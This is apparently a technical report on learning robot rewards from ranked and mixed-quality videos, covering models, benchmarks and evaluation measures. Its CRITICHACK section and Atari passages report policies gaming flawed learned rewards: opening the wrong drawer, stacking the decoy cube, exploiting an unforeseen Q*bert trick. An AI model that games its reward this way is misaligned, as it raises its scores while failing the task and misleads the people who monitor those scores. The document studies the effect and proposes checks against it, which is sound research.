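Rank2Reward's classifier doesn't solve the problem, even though its training includes the robot's failures. It learns to recognise all the robot's images, including those of successful attempts, and isn't trained to rate a toppled mug below a mug on a mat. The people in the laboratory give the mug on the mat 4 points and the toppled mug none. Information about which outcomes are worse has to come from outside the successful videos, such as from recordings of worse attempts that somebody has ranked.

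## Rewards learned from better and worse behaviour

Suppose the person in the kitchen films two more attempts, one ending with the mug on a mat and the other with it on the floor, and then ranks all three videos. The ranking shows that the mat is a better place for the mug than the floor, which no number of successful videos could show. A learning algorithm can now look for a reward whose returns put the videos in the same order.

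### From comparisons to a reward

The standard approach reuses the formula for a noisy judge, with inferred returns in place of true ones and $\beta=1$. In this role it goes by the name of the *Bradley-Terry* model:

$$\Pr(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{\hat G(\tau_1)}}{e^{\hat G(\tau_1)}+e^{\hat G(\tau_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$. If the inferred returns are 8 and 5, it is $1/(1+e^{-3})\approx0.95$. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimising

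$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{(\tau^+,\tau^-)}\log\frac{e^{\hat G(\tau^+)}}{e^{\hat G(\tau^+)}+e^{\hat G(\tau^-)}}$$

where $\tau^+$ is the preferred trajectory in each pair. A pair with returns of 8 and 5 adds 0.05 to the loss if the preferred trajectory has the 8, and 3.05 if it has the 5, so training works mostly on pairs that are in the wrong order. A reward of zero everywhere, which fits any set of successful videos, gives every comparison a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. A single ranked pair is enough to rule it out.

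A consistent ranking still doesn't reveal how far apart the returns are, but the algorithm has to choose some distance. Suppose inferred returns must lie between 0 and 10. For the ranking of rack, mat and floor, the loss is lowest at returns of 10, 5 and 0, because equal gaps keep neighbouring returns from being too close. This spacing comes from the loss rather than from the person who ranked the videos. If a robot succeeds half the time when reaching for the rack, its average inferred return is the same as for using the mat, although reaching is truly better by 1 point.

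### Doing better than the demonstrator

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced this way of learning from ranked recordings without actions. The method, T-REX, was meant to outperform the demonstrator. Most inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so a robot that maximises it reproduces the demonstrator's flaws. T-REX instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. If fast runs rank above slow ones, for example, a reward for speed fits the ranking and gives an even faster run a higher return than any of the demonstrations.

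For each of eight Atari games, the researchers took 12 recordings of an agent at successive stages of its training and hid the score from the reward network. Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, so for most games the researchers cut the recordings into clips of 50 to 100 observations and trained the network on 6,000 pairs of equally long clips. Each clip received the rank of its recording. Many of these labels are arbitrary, since two attempts at the mug task may be identical until the last second, but the errors partly average out.

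In seven of the eight games, agents trained on the learned reward beat the best recording. In Breakout, for example, they scored 221, against 32 for the best recording. The exception was Hero, where they scored 0 against 13,235. The learned reward for Pong favoured long games without a clear winner. A high score doesn't prove that the reward ranks behaviour well. In Q\*bert the reward extrapolated poorly, but the agent found a repeatable trick that no recording contained and scored 32,346, against 800 for the best recording.

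The demonstrator and the learner in these games had the same body and saw the same screen, so the experiments do not show whether a ranking helps when the bodies differ.

### Mixed-quality videos of several bodies

Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, studied that question in the simulated sweeping task that Zakka and colleagues used for XIRL. They trained a good policy for each body and then made its actions increasingly random, producing attempts that swept from none to all three of the blocks into the zone. The reward methods learned from 200 videos of each of three bodies. The researchers then used each learned reward to train a fourth body, the medium-length stick, which did not appear in the videos.

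| Method | Extra information | Result for the new body |
|---|---|---|
| XIRL on successful videos | None | Best: swept in all three blocks |
| XIRL on mixed videos | Images of the finished task | Got no block close to the zone |
| Classifier for the finished task | Images of the finished task | Poor |
| Bradley-Terry reward | 5,000 comparisons | Good, but below XIRL on successes |
| Embedding from ranked triples | Many ranked triples, images of the finished task | Poor |
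| XIRL within groups of similar quality | A quality rating for each video, images of the finished task | Slightly below the Bradley-Terry reward |

XIRL's performance collapsed on mixed data even though it had information about what the finished task looked like, so the fault probably lay in the embedding. XIRL trains the embedding by making round trips between videos to match moments at a similar stage. If one video ends with every block in the zone and another with none, the training still tends to match their endings. In one failed attempt that Mattson and colleagues plotted, the resulting reward still rose sharply. Applying the round trips only to videos of similar quality largely avoided this.

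The Bradley-Terry reward jumped when blocks entered the zone but gave little guidance in between, and it hardly rewarded anything after the second block. Agents trained on it tried to sweep in as many blocks as they could with one push.

A computer with access to the true reward supplied all the comparisons and ratings, so the study provides little evidence about human judges. It does show that a reward that ranks attempts more accurately can still train a worse policy. On held-out attempts by the new body, Kendall's correlation with the true returns was 0.61 for the collapsed version of XIRL and 0.52 for the grouped version, but the grouped version trained a much better policy.

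### Learning from scored states

A simulator can supply more than an order, because it can put a number on any state. Schwarzer and colleagues use such numbers to learn the map from behaviour to reward. One network, $f$, summarises a set of recordings of a task, and another, $g$, uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. They train both by minimising

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(g\bigl(s,f(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N)\bigr)-r(s)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

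over many tasks with known rewards. The scored states don't have to come from the recordings. The recordings identify the task, and the states can cover everything the robot might do, including the failures that no demonstrator would show.

In the gesture experiment described earlier, the networks learned from 1,280 simulated tasks in Meta-World, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 scored states. The inferred rewards did nearly as well as the true ones (0.82 against 0.90). Three imitation methods scored zero or less, meaning the robot ended no closer to the goal than it began.

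The method needs a lot of data. In a harder version, where the demonstrator's arm circled around the wrong place, the score was 0.78 with the full data set, 0.50 with 80 tasks, and 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 scored states per task. Most failures came from the gaps in coverage mentioned earlier, where the inferred reward could have a false peak. Keeping the robot close to the demonstrations, as an imitation method could, does not help when the demonstrations are only gestures, so Schwarzer and colleagues suggest keeping it close to the scored states or scoring new states as the robot reaches them. Their networks take states as input, so a kitchen video would first need an image encoder.

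Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, do start from images. They use a simulator's rewards only to decide which of two moments is better, then train on these pairs with a loss similar to Bradley-Terry. To collect bad states, they let an expert policy solve a task, switch to random actions until the task is no longer solved, and then switch back to the expert. On new pairs, the model was right more than 80% of the time when the rewards differed by 6% to 70% of their range, but less often when they differed by more. Some of the largest differences are between nearly identical images, such as those just before and just after an object slips from the gripper. Because the model is trained to compare single moments, even a perfect model's rewards could add up to the wrong ranking of whole attempts, as progress scores did in the example of hovering above the rack.

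### How general reward models obtain bad examples

Real robots have no simulator to score their states, and public robot datasets contain mostly successes. Two general reward models from 2026 were therefore trained with bad examples, many of them made artificially. Both models start from a vision-language model and take a video and a written instruction as input.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to score a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Their successes come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. Their real failures come from RoboArena, a project in which people run robot policies in different laboratories and score the results. They create more failures by pairing successful videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns partial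 credit for "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did move the pepper, but none for "clean the pot". They also cut successful videos short. A vision-language model then discards examples whose score doesn't fit the video.

*Robometer*, by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), trains a model on over a million recordings of people and of 21 kinds of robot. On successful videos, the model learns to predict progress that rises evenly from 0 to 1. It also learns to pick the better of two videos. Each pair contrasts a success with a real failure, a video of the right task with one of another task, or a normal video with a version that runs partly or wholly backwards. Comparing videos lets the model learn from failures without progress scores for them, as long as they are known to be worse. Both videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

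The comparisons don't constrain Robometer's returns as directly as they do in T-REX. One output of the network predicts progress, which becomes the robot's reward, and a separate output picks the better video. The comparisons can affect the reward only through the layers the two outputs share, so the summed progress doesn't have to agree with them. They still helped on recordings from new scenes, where the correlation between the true ranking and the model's final reward was 0.31 with progress training alone, 0.54 with comparisons that used no real failures, and 0.64 with real failures added.

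Each source of bad examples teaches something different:

| Bad example | What a model can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure | How grasps slip and mugs fall | Robots, tasks and accidents that nobody recorded |
| Shortened success | A mug held above the rack isn't finished | Anything going wrong, since every movement is competent |
| Reversed success | Taking the mug out again loses progress | Falls and spills, which don't look like careful placing in reverse |
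| Swapped instruction | The score depends on the task requested | Poor execution of the right task |

Lee and colleagues retrained the smaller of their two models without the manufactured failures to measure what those failures contribute. The numbers are average errors on the five-point scale.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | Real attempts from RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
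| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or swapped instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a general model needs the manufactured examples, because RoboArena covers only one kind of robot. The second column supports this. However, every failure outside RoboArena in that benchmark was made by the same swapping and cutting used for the training data, although people checked the labels. On real failures, the manufactured examples made almost no difference. They may still help with other robots, but the benchmark has no real failures by other robots to test this.

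### The argument for recording bad behaviour

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that reliable reward models need recordings of failed, careless and even dangerous robot behaviour, and that laboratories should stop throwing them away. Their evidence comes from RoboArena, where a person scored each attempt from 0 to 100. They added up each reward model's rewards over an attempt and counted how often the totals ranked two attempts in the same order as the human scores.

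Three reward models from different families agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs when the task was to pick up an object and put it down. On tasks that required a tool, such as wiping a whiteboard, agreement fell to 52% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models erred, they tended to give too much reward. In a separate recording, a robot lifted a lid and, against its instructions, knocked it into a bowl, but all three models' rewards kept rising.

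Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to one model's prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures hardly helped. Descriptions with video raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. On the hardest tasks, accuracy rose only when the examples also included a reward for each moment, and then by about 10%. To get these rewards, they had the model score two attempts ten times and kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the human preference between them.

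The last step added human judgement as well as footage, so the gain on hard tasks is better evidence for collecting labelled failures than for collecting failures alone. The examples also came from the same tasks as the test, so it is unclear whether the correction would work on new tasks.

A camera can't measure how hard a gripper squeezes, so critics could argue that the real problem is missing sensors. Tian and colleagues answer that people judged these attempts well without such measurements. That is a good answer for visible failures such as spilled nuts and toppled bowls, but not for the mug that cracks on the side facing away from the camera.

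Another alternative is a reward model that also estimates its uncertainty, so that the robot can avoid behaviour where the uncertainty is high. Tian and colleagues doubt that those estimates could be calibrated with successes alone, because a false positive is a failure scored as a success.

### Who does the ranking

Human rankings contain errors. For the Atari recordings, Brown and colleagues collected six judgements per pair from online workers, took the most common answer and dropped ties. The resulting labels were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Agents trained on the learned rewards still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a simulated hopping task with deliberately introduced errors, T-REX still worked with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. The researchers also tried ranking a learning agent's recordings by time, assuming later ones were better.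 This requires no human judgements and worked about as well in most cases, but the agent has to improve as it learns.

Comparisons also take time. In the sweeping task, the Bradley-Terry reward used 5,000 comparisons, while sorting the 600 videos by quality took one rating per video. A model can do some of the labelling, but less accurately. *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 124,354 simulated attempts, about 70% of them failures, and labelled what went wrong in a subset. Two human annotators agreed on 92.5% of the labels they checked, while labels from Google's Gemini agreed with the human reference 82.2% of the time.

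Some disagreements about which behaviour is better have no answer that holds in every setting. An online worker can tell that a mug on the floor is a failure, but not that this laboratory's mat has to stay dry. Automatic labelling rules have the same problem. One recent rule gives 0.2 points for each milestone that a simulated robot reaches in order, from touching the object to finishing the task. Under such a rule, a mug that falls from just above the rack could earn 0.8, and a mug set down safely on the mat 0.6. The people in the laboratory value the fall at 0 and the safe placement at 4, so a reward model trained on the rule's labels would learn the wrong order.

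### Comparing different bodies

Ranking attempts by different bodies requires deciding how to account for speed. In Mattson and colleagues' study, the long stick finishes sooner than the others, so they preferred the attempt with the higher average reward per step. The Bradley-Terry formula, however, uses the sum of the rewards. Suppose one attempt averages 0.6 over 50 steps and another averages 0.5 over 110. They would label the first as better, but the totals are 30 and 55. The true reward would therefore fit this label badly, and a learned reward has to differ from the true one to fit better.

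If a person performs all the good attempts and a robot all the bad ones, a reward for the presence of a human hand fits every comparison, but it doesn't depend on what the gripper does. Mattson and colleagues avoided this problem because each type of body in their data appeared at every level of quality. For the mug, the simplest protection is to compare human attempts only with human attempts, and robot attempts only with robot attempts.

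### Do substitute failures resemble real ones?

Deliberate failures are easier to collect than a robot's own mistakes, but may look different from them. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) compared four sources of failure data: a real arm guided through failures by hand, a trained policy's own attempts, videos of a person failing on purpose, and failures generated in a simulated copy of the scene. They adapted Robometer with each kind of data and used the adapted versions to train a real robot arm to remove a lid, pour from a cup and stack cups.

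The robot succeeded in 40% of its trials on average with the original Robometer as the reward, and in 60% to 73% with the adapted versions. Failures guided by hand gave the best result, but each condition had only 60 trials, so the gap between the best and worst source was eight successes and could easily be chance. In cup stacking, some cups were already stacked at the start, and the original model predicted about half the task's progress before the robot had moved anything. Training on that reward cut the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%.

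More failures didn't always help. Adapting the model on ten policy attempts per task improved its ranking of new attempts, but using twenty made the ranking worse than with no adaptation. Simulated failures showed a similar decline beyond ten. Larger data sets also meant longer training, so Thiruvenkadam and colleagues can't tell whether the added data or the longer training caused the decline. Plain simulated images worked as well as realistic ones at five examples per task, but at ten only the realistic ones brought an improvement.

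The result for human video is the most relevant to the phone on the shelf. A person can film ten failed attempts in a few minutes, and in these experiments such videos improved the robot's training despite the difference between a hand and a gripper. However, the person filmed them in the robot's own scene, and a human judge told the robot after every attempt whether it had succeeded, so the reward model only had to score what happened during the attempt. If a robot relied on the inferred reward alone, the reward model would also have to recognise success.

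## Testing whether a learned reward ranks behaviour correctly

Researchers check a learned reward with four main measures, which test different rankings. A reward can score well on one measure and still train a robot badly.

### Four measures and the rankings they test

*Value-order correlation* (VOC) correlates the score of each frame in one video of a successful execution with the frame's time in the video. A value of 1 means the scores rise steadily from start to finish. VOC compares moments within one execution, so it does not test the trajectory order or the policy order.

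A program that ignores the images and outputs the share of the video that has elapsed gets a perfect VOC. For a five-frame video, it outputs 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, even if the robot drops the mug. When Liang and colleagues included such a program in their tests, its VOC was 1.000, higher than that of any learned model. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that a test using only steady successes can't distinguish a model that recognises progress from one that only tracks the passage of time, so a test also needs failures, reversals, pauses and recoveries.

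*Kendall's tau* measures how well a reward ranks executions against each other. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The version called $\tau_a$ includes ties in the total number of pairs. The clock gives every video a final value of 1, so all its pairs are ties and its $\tau_a$ is 0.

Kendall's tau tests whether a learned reward orders trajectories correctly if researchers rank the trajectories by their inferred returns. Many benchmarks rank them by final score instead. The two rankings agree when the robot's reward is the change in score and all trajectories start from the same score. They can differ when the reward is the score itself, as they did for the robot that hovered above the rack.

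Tian and colleagues measured *pairwise agreement with people*, the share of human preferences that the inferred returns reproduce. If there are no ties, an agreement of $A$ corresponds to a Kendall's tau of $2A-1$. Their agreement of 72% to 77% on picking and placing therefore corresponds to a tau of 0.44 to 0.54, and their 52% to 62% on tool use to only 0.04 to 0.24.

All these measures would pass a reward that gives the mug's three outcomes 10, 8 and 0 points instead of 10, 4 and 0, because every single execution is in the right place. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Muslimani and colleagues propose, can catch the error. It compares probability distributions over trajectories, so the list of things to rank can include a policy that sometimes fails. The formula is a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties:

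$$\sigma=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+X)(C+D+Y)}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs in the right order, $D$ the number in the wrong order, $X$ the number tied only by the reward, and $Y$ the number tied only by the person.

For example, a test could compare four items: a mug certain to reach the rack, a mug certain to reach the mat, a certain drop, and a reach that succeeds half the time. Their true values are 10, 4, 0 and 5, and their inferred values are 10, 8, 0 and 5. The inferred reward orders five of the six pairs correctly but ranks the mat above the uncertain reach, so $\sigma=(5-1)/6\approx0.67$. Without the uncertain reach, the coefficient would be 1.

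Computing the coefficient requires a person who can rank the items, but not the true reward. In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, participants picked a reward that trained a good policy 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient. But ranking uncertain prospects is harder than ranking videos, and the result covers only the policies on the list. The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight, even though the one wrong pair in the mug example determines what the robot does, much as one misplaced execution in 100 did earlier.

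### Real failures in RRM-Bench-1K

In November 2026, Liang and colleagues published RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots. The robots ran learned policies on 52 tasks, so their mistakes arose naturally. The benchmark covers five embodiments, three with one arm and two with two, and up to three cameras filmed each execution.

People marked each completion, failed attempt, loss and recovery in the videos. Rules then turned these marks into a reference score for every moment. The score falls when the robot undoes something it had achieved. The reference also separates what happened from what a given camera shows.

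Four groups of videos, or suites, separate success from things that usually accompany it.

| Suite | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot wipes with an empty gripper | A lower score than for a wipe that works |
| Wrong object or place | A neat placement at the wrong destination | A lower score than for the right destination |
| Success later undone | The robot knocks over a shelf after putting books on it | A drop in the score |
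| Decisive view missing | The wrist camera doesn't show the placement | No verdict, or a less certain one |

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and a model that chooses among fixed answers. Most of the results below come from single-camera videos.

#### Choosing among finished attempts

Final scores were useful for choosing among whole executions. In each of 28 tasks, the researchers picked the execution with the highest final score. With scores from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, this was the most complete execution 85% of the time. The rate was 75% with Flora-Rewarder (a different system from FLORA), the best specialised model on this test, and would be 44% with a random pick.

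The scores also worked as a filter for completed executions. Overall, 47% of executions were fully completed, compared with 100% of the tenth that Robometer scored highest and 93% of the tenth that RoboReward scored highest.

Some models gave high scores to failed executions much more often than others. In the table, false credit is the share of the 34 failed executions in the first two suites whose final score reached the median for completed executions of the same task. The column on falls combines the share of real losses that a model detects with the share of its reported losses that are real, on a scale from 0 to 1.

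| Evaluator | VOC | $\tau_a$ of final scores | Detecting falls (F1) | False credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 6% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 9% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 50% |
| TOPReward | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 56% |

VLAC-Cut, a model trained on recordings with failures and recoveries, detects falls better than any other specialised model with one camera, but it rates half of these failed attempts as highly as a typical success. RoboReward filters finished attempts well, but its score for detecting falls is only 0.07, partly because its five grades are too coarse to reflect most changes.

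#### Following an attempt from moment to moment

The column on falls comes from a separate test. The researchers sampled one frame per second and kept the 17,381 steps where the reference score changed. The score rose in about 90% of these steps and fell in the other 1,702.

Because rises are so common, a program that always answers "rising" gets an F1 of 0.95 for rises. Its F1 for falls is 0, which brings its average to 0.47. Half of the 18 specialised models tested with a single camera had a lower average.

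No evaluator reliably detected drops in progress. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given all the frames at once, it found only 24% of the real drops, though 74% of the drops it reported were real. When it compared two neighbouring frames at a time, it found 36%, but only 33% of its reports were correct. Most specialised models instead reported drops while the robot was making progress, and the median one did so in a quarter of those steps.

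How often the general-purpose models reported a fall also depended on its cause. About 41% of the falls followed a drop or a failed release, and the models reported these far more often than they reported falls overall. But they reported the 54 falls that followed a placement at the wrong destination at hardly more than their usual rate, and when they saw whole videos, they found at most 6% of them. Liang and colleagues suggest that a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction.

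Models responded better when the robot lost progress it had already made. Robometer detected 55% of these setbacks, but the figure is uncertain because the benchmark contains only 66 of them, from seven executions. In one of the seven, a robot putting books back knocked the shelf over after about 20 seconds. The researchers plotted nine models' scores for this execution. Five scores fell almost to zero, and two ended higher than before the accident.

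How much these errors affect training depends on how the score is converted into a reward. If the reward is the change in score, a false dip cancels out when the score recovers, as it did for the jammed peg. But if the score doesn't fall when progress is lost, the final score stays too high, which changes the ranking. If the reward is the score itself, even a temporary error changes the return.

#### When the camera misses the result

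The last suite compares clear and poorer views of the same execution. The poorer view lowered the average F1 of 24 of 26 evaluators. In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. When comparing neighbouring frames of these videos, six of the seven general-purpose models still labelled 55% to 99% of the steps as progress. Their instructions required an answer, and the specialised models also had no output for insufficient evidence.

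Adding camera views helped models that could combine them. GPT-6.1 Sol's average F1 rose from 0.64 with one view to 0.73 with three. No model can score a difference that none of its cameras records, but these results show that models also fail to detect when this has happened.

### Unfamiliar robots, viewpoints and tasks

*RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how many seconds remain until a robot completes its task. The training labels come directly from the video's time stamps, so training needs no human preferences. The negative of the prediction serves as a potential, and the robot's reward is the change in that potential.

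They tested it on 976 executions from six collections not used in its training. The collections differ in institution, robot, camera position and task, and each task has failed, mediocre and successful attempts. The larger of two versions reached an average $\tau_a$ of 0.704, compared with 0.655 for the full version of Robometer, which also learns from comparisons between videos, and 0.292 for a version trained only on progress.

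A $\tau_a$ of 0.704 means that about 85% of pairs are in the right order if there are no ties. Results varied widely around this average, with 1.000 on one collection and 0.450 on another.

Time stamps can lead a model to track elapsed time alone. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues sampled frames at irregular intervals and often shuffled them during training. When they sampled at regular intervals instead, $\tau_a$ fell to 0.207, and without the shuffling it fell to 0.159. The model had evidently learned to rely on a frame's position in the sequence, which doesn't indicate whether the attempt is going well.

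RynnValue's lead over Robometer reversed on RRM-Bench-1K, where Robometer had a $\tau_a$ of 0.47 and the two versions of RynnValue had 0.39 and 0.42. The two benchmarks use different executions and definitions of quality, so neither result is wrong. But a ranking of reward models on one set of recordings is weak evidence about which model will do better in another laboratory.

Huang and colleagues also used the model to train policies on four real tasks. Success averaged 72.5% when the robots practised with its reward, compared with 52.5% for the best alternative. This is direct evidence that the reward helps, but success rates don't show what the robots did in the failed attempts, or whether training made some kinds of failure more common.

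### Training a robot against a frozen reward

Luo, Xu and colleagues studied those failures in *CRITICHACK* (October 2026). They trained simulated robots on learned rewards that stayed fixed during training, then used the simulator's record of positions and contacts to label what the robots had done. The reward models received only images and a written instruction.

In the first task, the robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Opening the upper drawer further instead counts as a *wrong object* failure. In the second, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or a similar red.

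The drawer robot started with a policy that opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. Each training run used 5,040 practice attempts. As a control, the researchers trained the same starting policy in the same way, using the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer was open as the reward. The table shows the changes in percentage points, measured on 512 test attempts per policy.

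| Reward used in training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True reward | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With either learned reward, successes and wrong-drawer failures rose together. Anyone tracking only the success rate would have concluded that training was working. The control shows that neither the task nor the learning algorithm caused the rise in wrong-drawer failures.

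The effect also appeared on a real robot arm, where Luo and colleagues ran each group of policies 120 times without further training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the true reward.

#### Why an accurate reward model failed

Before training, Robometer scored a random success from the starting policy's attempts above a random failure 85% of the time, which made it look accurate. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, close to guessing. The overall figure was still high because 352 of the 424 failures were of other kinds, and Robometer scored successes above those 91% of the time.

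Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that maximises reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Let $p_0(c)$ be the starting probability of an outcome $c$, and let $\lambda$ be the weight of the penalty. The best policy then produces the outcome with probability

$$p(c)\propto p_0(c)\;\mathbb E_0\bigl[e^{\hat G/\lambda}\mid c\bigr]$$

where the average is over the starting policy's attempts that end in $c$. With a heavy penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of all attempts. It doesn't have to score higher than a success.

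In the drawer task, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. The other failures must therefore have averaged about 0.18. We can illustrate the effect by giving every attempt the average score of its kind and setting $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gives changes of about the right size.

| Outcome | Before training | Formula | After training on Robometer | After training on the true reward |
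|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 30% | 27% | 31% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 23% | 25% | 16% |
| Other failure | 69% | 47% | 48% | 53% |

Training on Robometer replaces low-scoring failures with both kinds of opened drawer, because both score well above the average.

The averages also show how the problem could get worse. They put the three outcomes in a sensible order, but the gaps are wrong, as they were when the mug on the mat scored 8. Suppose a robot could open the upper drawer every time, while its attempts at the middle one succeeded with probability $p$ and otherwise scored 0.18. It would earn more from the middle drawer only if

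$$0.64p+0.18(1-p)>0.61$$

which requires a success rate above about 93%. Below that, a robot that maximises this reward opens the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues saw success fall under stronger optimisation. In a simpler version of the experiment, the robot could choose only among 24 fixed sequences of random numbers that steer its movements. One learning algorithm concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences, and wrong-drawer failures replaced successes.

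#### A prediction made before training

The stacking task was a harder test of the explanation. The starting policy tended to pick a cube by its position, so wrong stacks mostly replaced right ones, and the outcome depended on which kind scored higher. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks built with a cube from the second position, whichever cube that was.

Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in one of three arrangements, the one with the near-red decoy in the second position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement. In the other two, wrong stacks disappeared, and success rose to 88% and 84%.

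The same reasoning led to a fix. After each attempt, the researchers copied the simulation, returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position in the copy, and had Robometer score the new images. An open upper drawer then earned no reward. Policies trained on these scores built no wrong stacks and did about as well on the drawer task as policies trained on the true reward. The fix requires a simulator and a way to tell which objects belong to the task. A written instruction names those objects, but a video only shows which ones the person moved.

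The study shows that such failures can arise with two widely used kinds of reward model, even when the success rate is rising. It covers only two tasks, both with a tempting wrong object in the scene, so it doesn't show how often the failures arise elsewhere.

### Why a fixed set of recordings cannot replace training

Robometer did well at choosing among finished executions in RRM-Bench-1K, and Luo and colleagues used the same kind of output, an assessment at the end of the attempt. However, the scores did not influence the policies in RRM-Bench-1K, whereas training changed the drawer policy to raise its scores.

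*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, distinguishes between using a score to select recordings or rank finished policies and using it to train a policy. Occasional errors tend to average out in selection and ranking, but a single kind of overrated behaviour can spoil training, and a fixed test set may contain few or no examples of that behaviour. In September 2026, the survey could cite controlled measurements of this effect only for language models. *CRITICHACK* provided one for robots a month later.

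One suggested test is to score the trained policy's attempts again with several models that weren't used in training. A policy that has learned to exploit one model should get low scores from the others. This works only if the models make different mistakes. In the drawer task, RoboReward gave attempts on the wrong drawer the same average score as successful ones, 0.95, so rescoring with it wouldn't have exposed the policy trained with Robometer.

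Luo and colleagues propose a less demanding check that uses a fixed set of attempts. Before training, they run the starting policy 120 to 512 times, have a simulator or a person label the outcomes, and compare the average score for each outcome. They expect training to make wrong-object failures more common if those failures score higher than the attempts they could replace. This forecast was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made it before training.

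This strong record suggests that recordings of the robot's own policy, labelled by type of failure, are much more informative than a general benchmark. But the check covers only failures that the starting policy already produces and that somebody has labelled. If the robot learns a new trick during training, as the Q\*bert agent did, no earlier recording contains it.

### Most tests specify the task in words

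A robot with only a kitchen video has to work out from the images which object matters and what counts as finished. RRM-Bench-1K, the RynnValue tests and *CRITICHACK* give the reward model this information in a written instruction. Good results on these tests therefore show that a model can judge an attempt when it is given the goal, but not that it can infer the goal from a video.

It isn't clear whether an instruction or a video is the harder kind of specification. Robometer seems to have responded to "open the drawer" but not to "middle". When the instruction named the upper drawer, the model still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. A video shows which drawer the person opened. But if the kitchen cabinet has three drawers and the laboratory's has four, the robot must infer whether the person meant to open the middle drawer, the second from the top or the one containing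 the spoons.

A few tests do use a demonstration. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) estimates progress by finding the moment in a demonstration that best matches an image and then comparing the two. In some cases, the demonstration and the image come from different camera positions. According to Liang and colleagues, its benchmark of more than 3,000 examples contains no failures from real executions.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Yuheng*, come closest to the kitchen problem. Their model receives several key images from one demonstration, which can show a human hand, and a progress value for each. For a new image, it estimates the probability $q_i$ that the image belongs with key image $i$, whose progress value is $p_i$. The score is the average

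$$\hat p=\sum_i q_i\,p_i$$

Their benchmark has a balanced mix of successful, mediocre, failed and incomplete attempts at unfamiliar tasks. The larger of their two models beat earlier specialised reward models by more than ten percentage points and also beat GPT-6 Astra.

However, the model also receives a written instruction, and a person or program has to supply part of the reward by choosing the progress values. Liu and colleagues point out that this choice is necessary because neither the goal nor the video determines the values. For example, reaching a drawer and touching it might count as 20% of the task under one scheme and 60% under another.

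Suppose the key images show the mug on the counter, in the hand, above the rack and in the rack, with values of 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 1. Under the formula, a mug on the mat can only get a mixture of these four values. The model could give it almost any score, depending on which image it rates as most similar. The true value is 4 out of 10, but nothing in the demonstration would lead the model to a mixture that gives this score.

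Other studies include the missing part of this test but leave out other parts. The sweeping-task experiments by Mattson and colleagues combined several bodies, true returns and policy training, but all in one flat simulated world. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* learned a reward from human video and used it for practice on a real robot, where it worked much better than earlier rewards based on temporal distance. But practice tests the reward only on behaviours that the robot happens to try, so it can't replace a comparison across a wide range of known failures.

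### A direct test

A test of the problem this report covers would combine these parts, starting with one human video and ending with a trained robot whose true return the experimenters know.

For each task, the reward model would receive a single source video of a person performing it, with no instruction, progress values or labelled objects. Repeating the test with several videos of the same task would show how much the result depends on the particular recording. Some target settings should differ from the source in only one respect, such as the camera position or the objects, so that a failure can be traced to that difference. Others should differ in all these respects.

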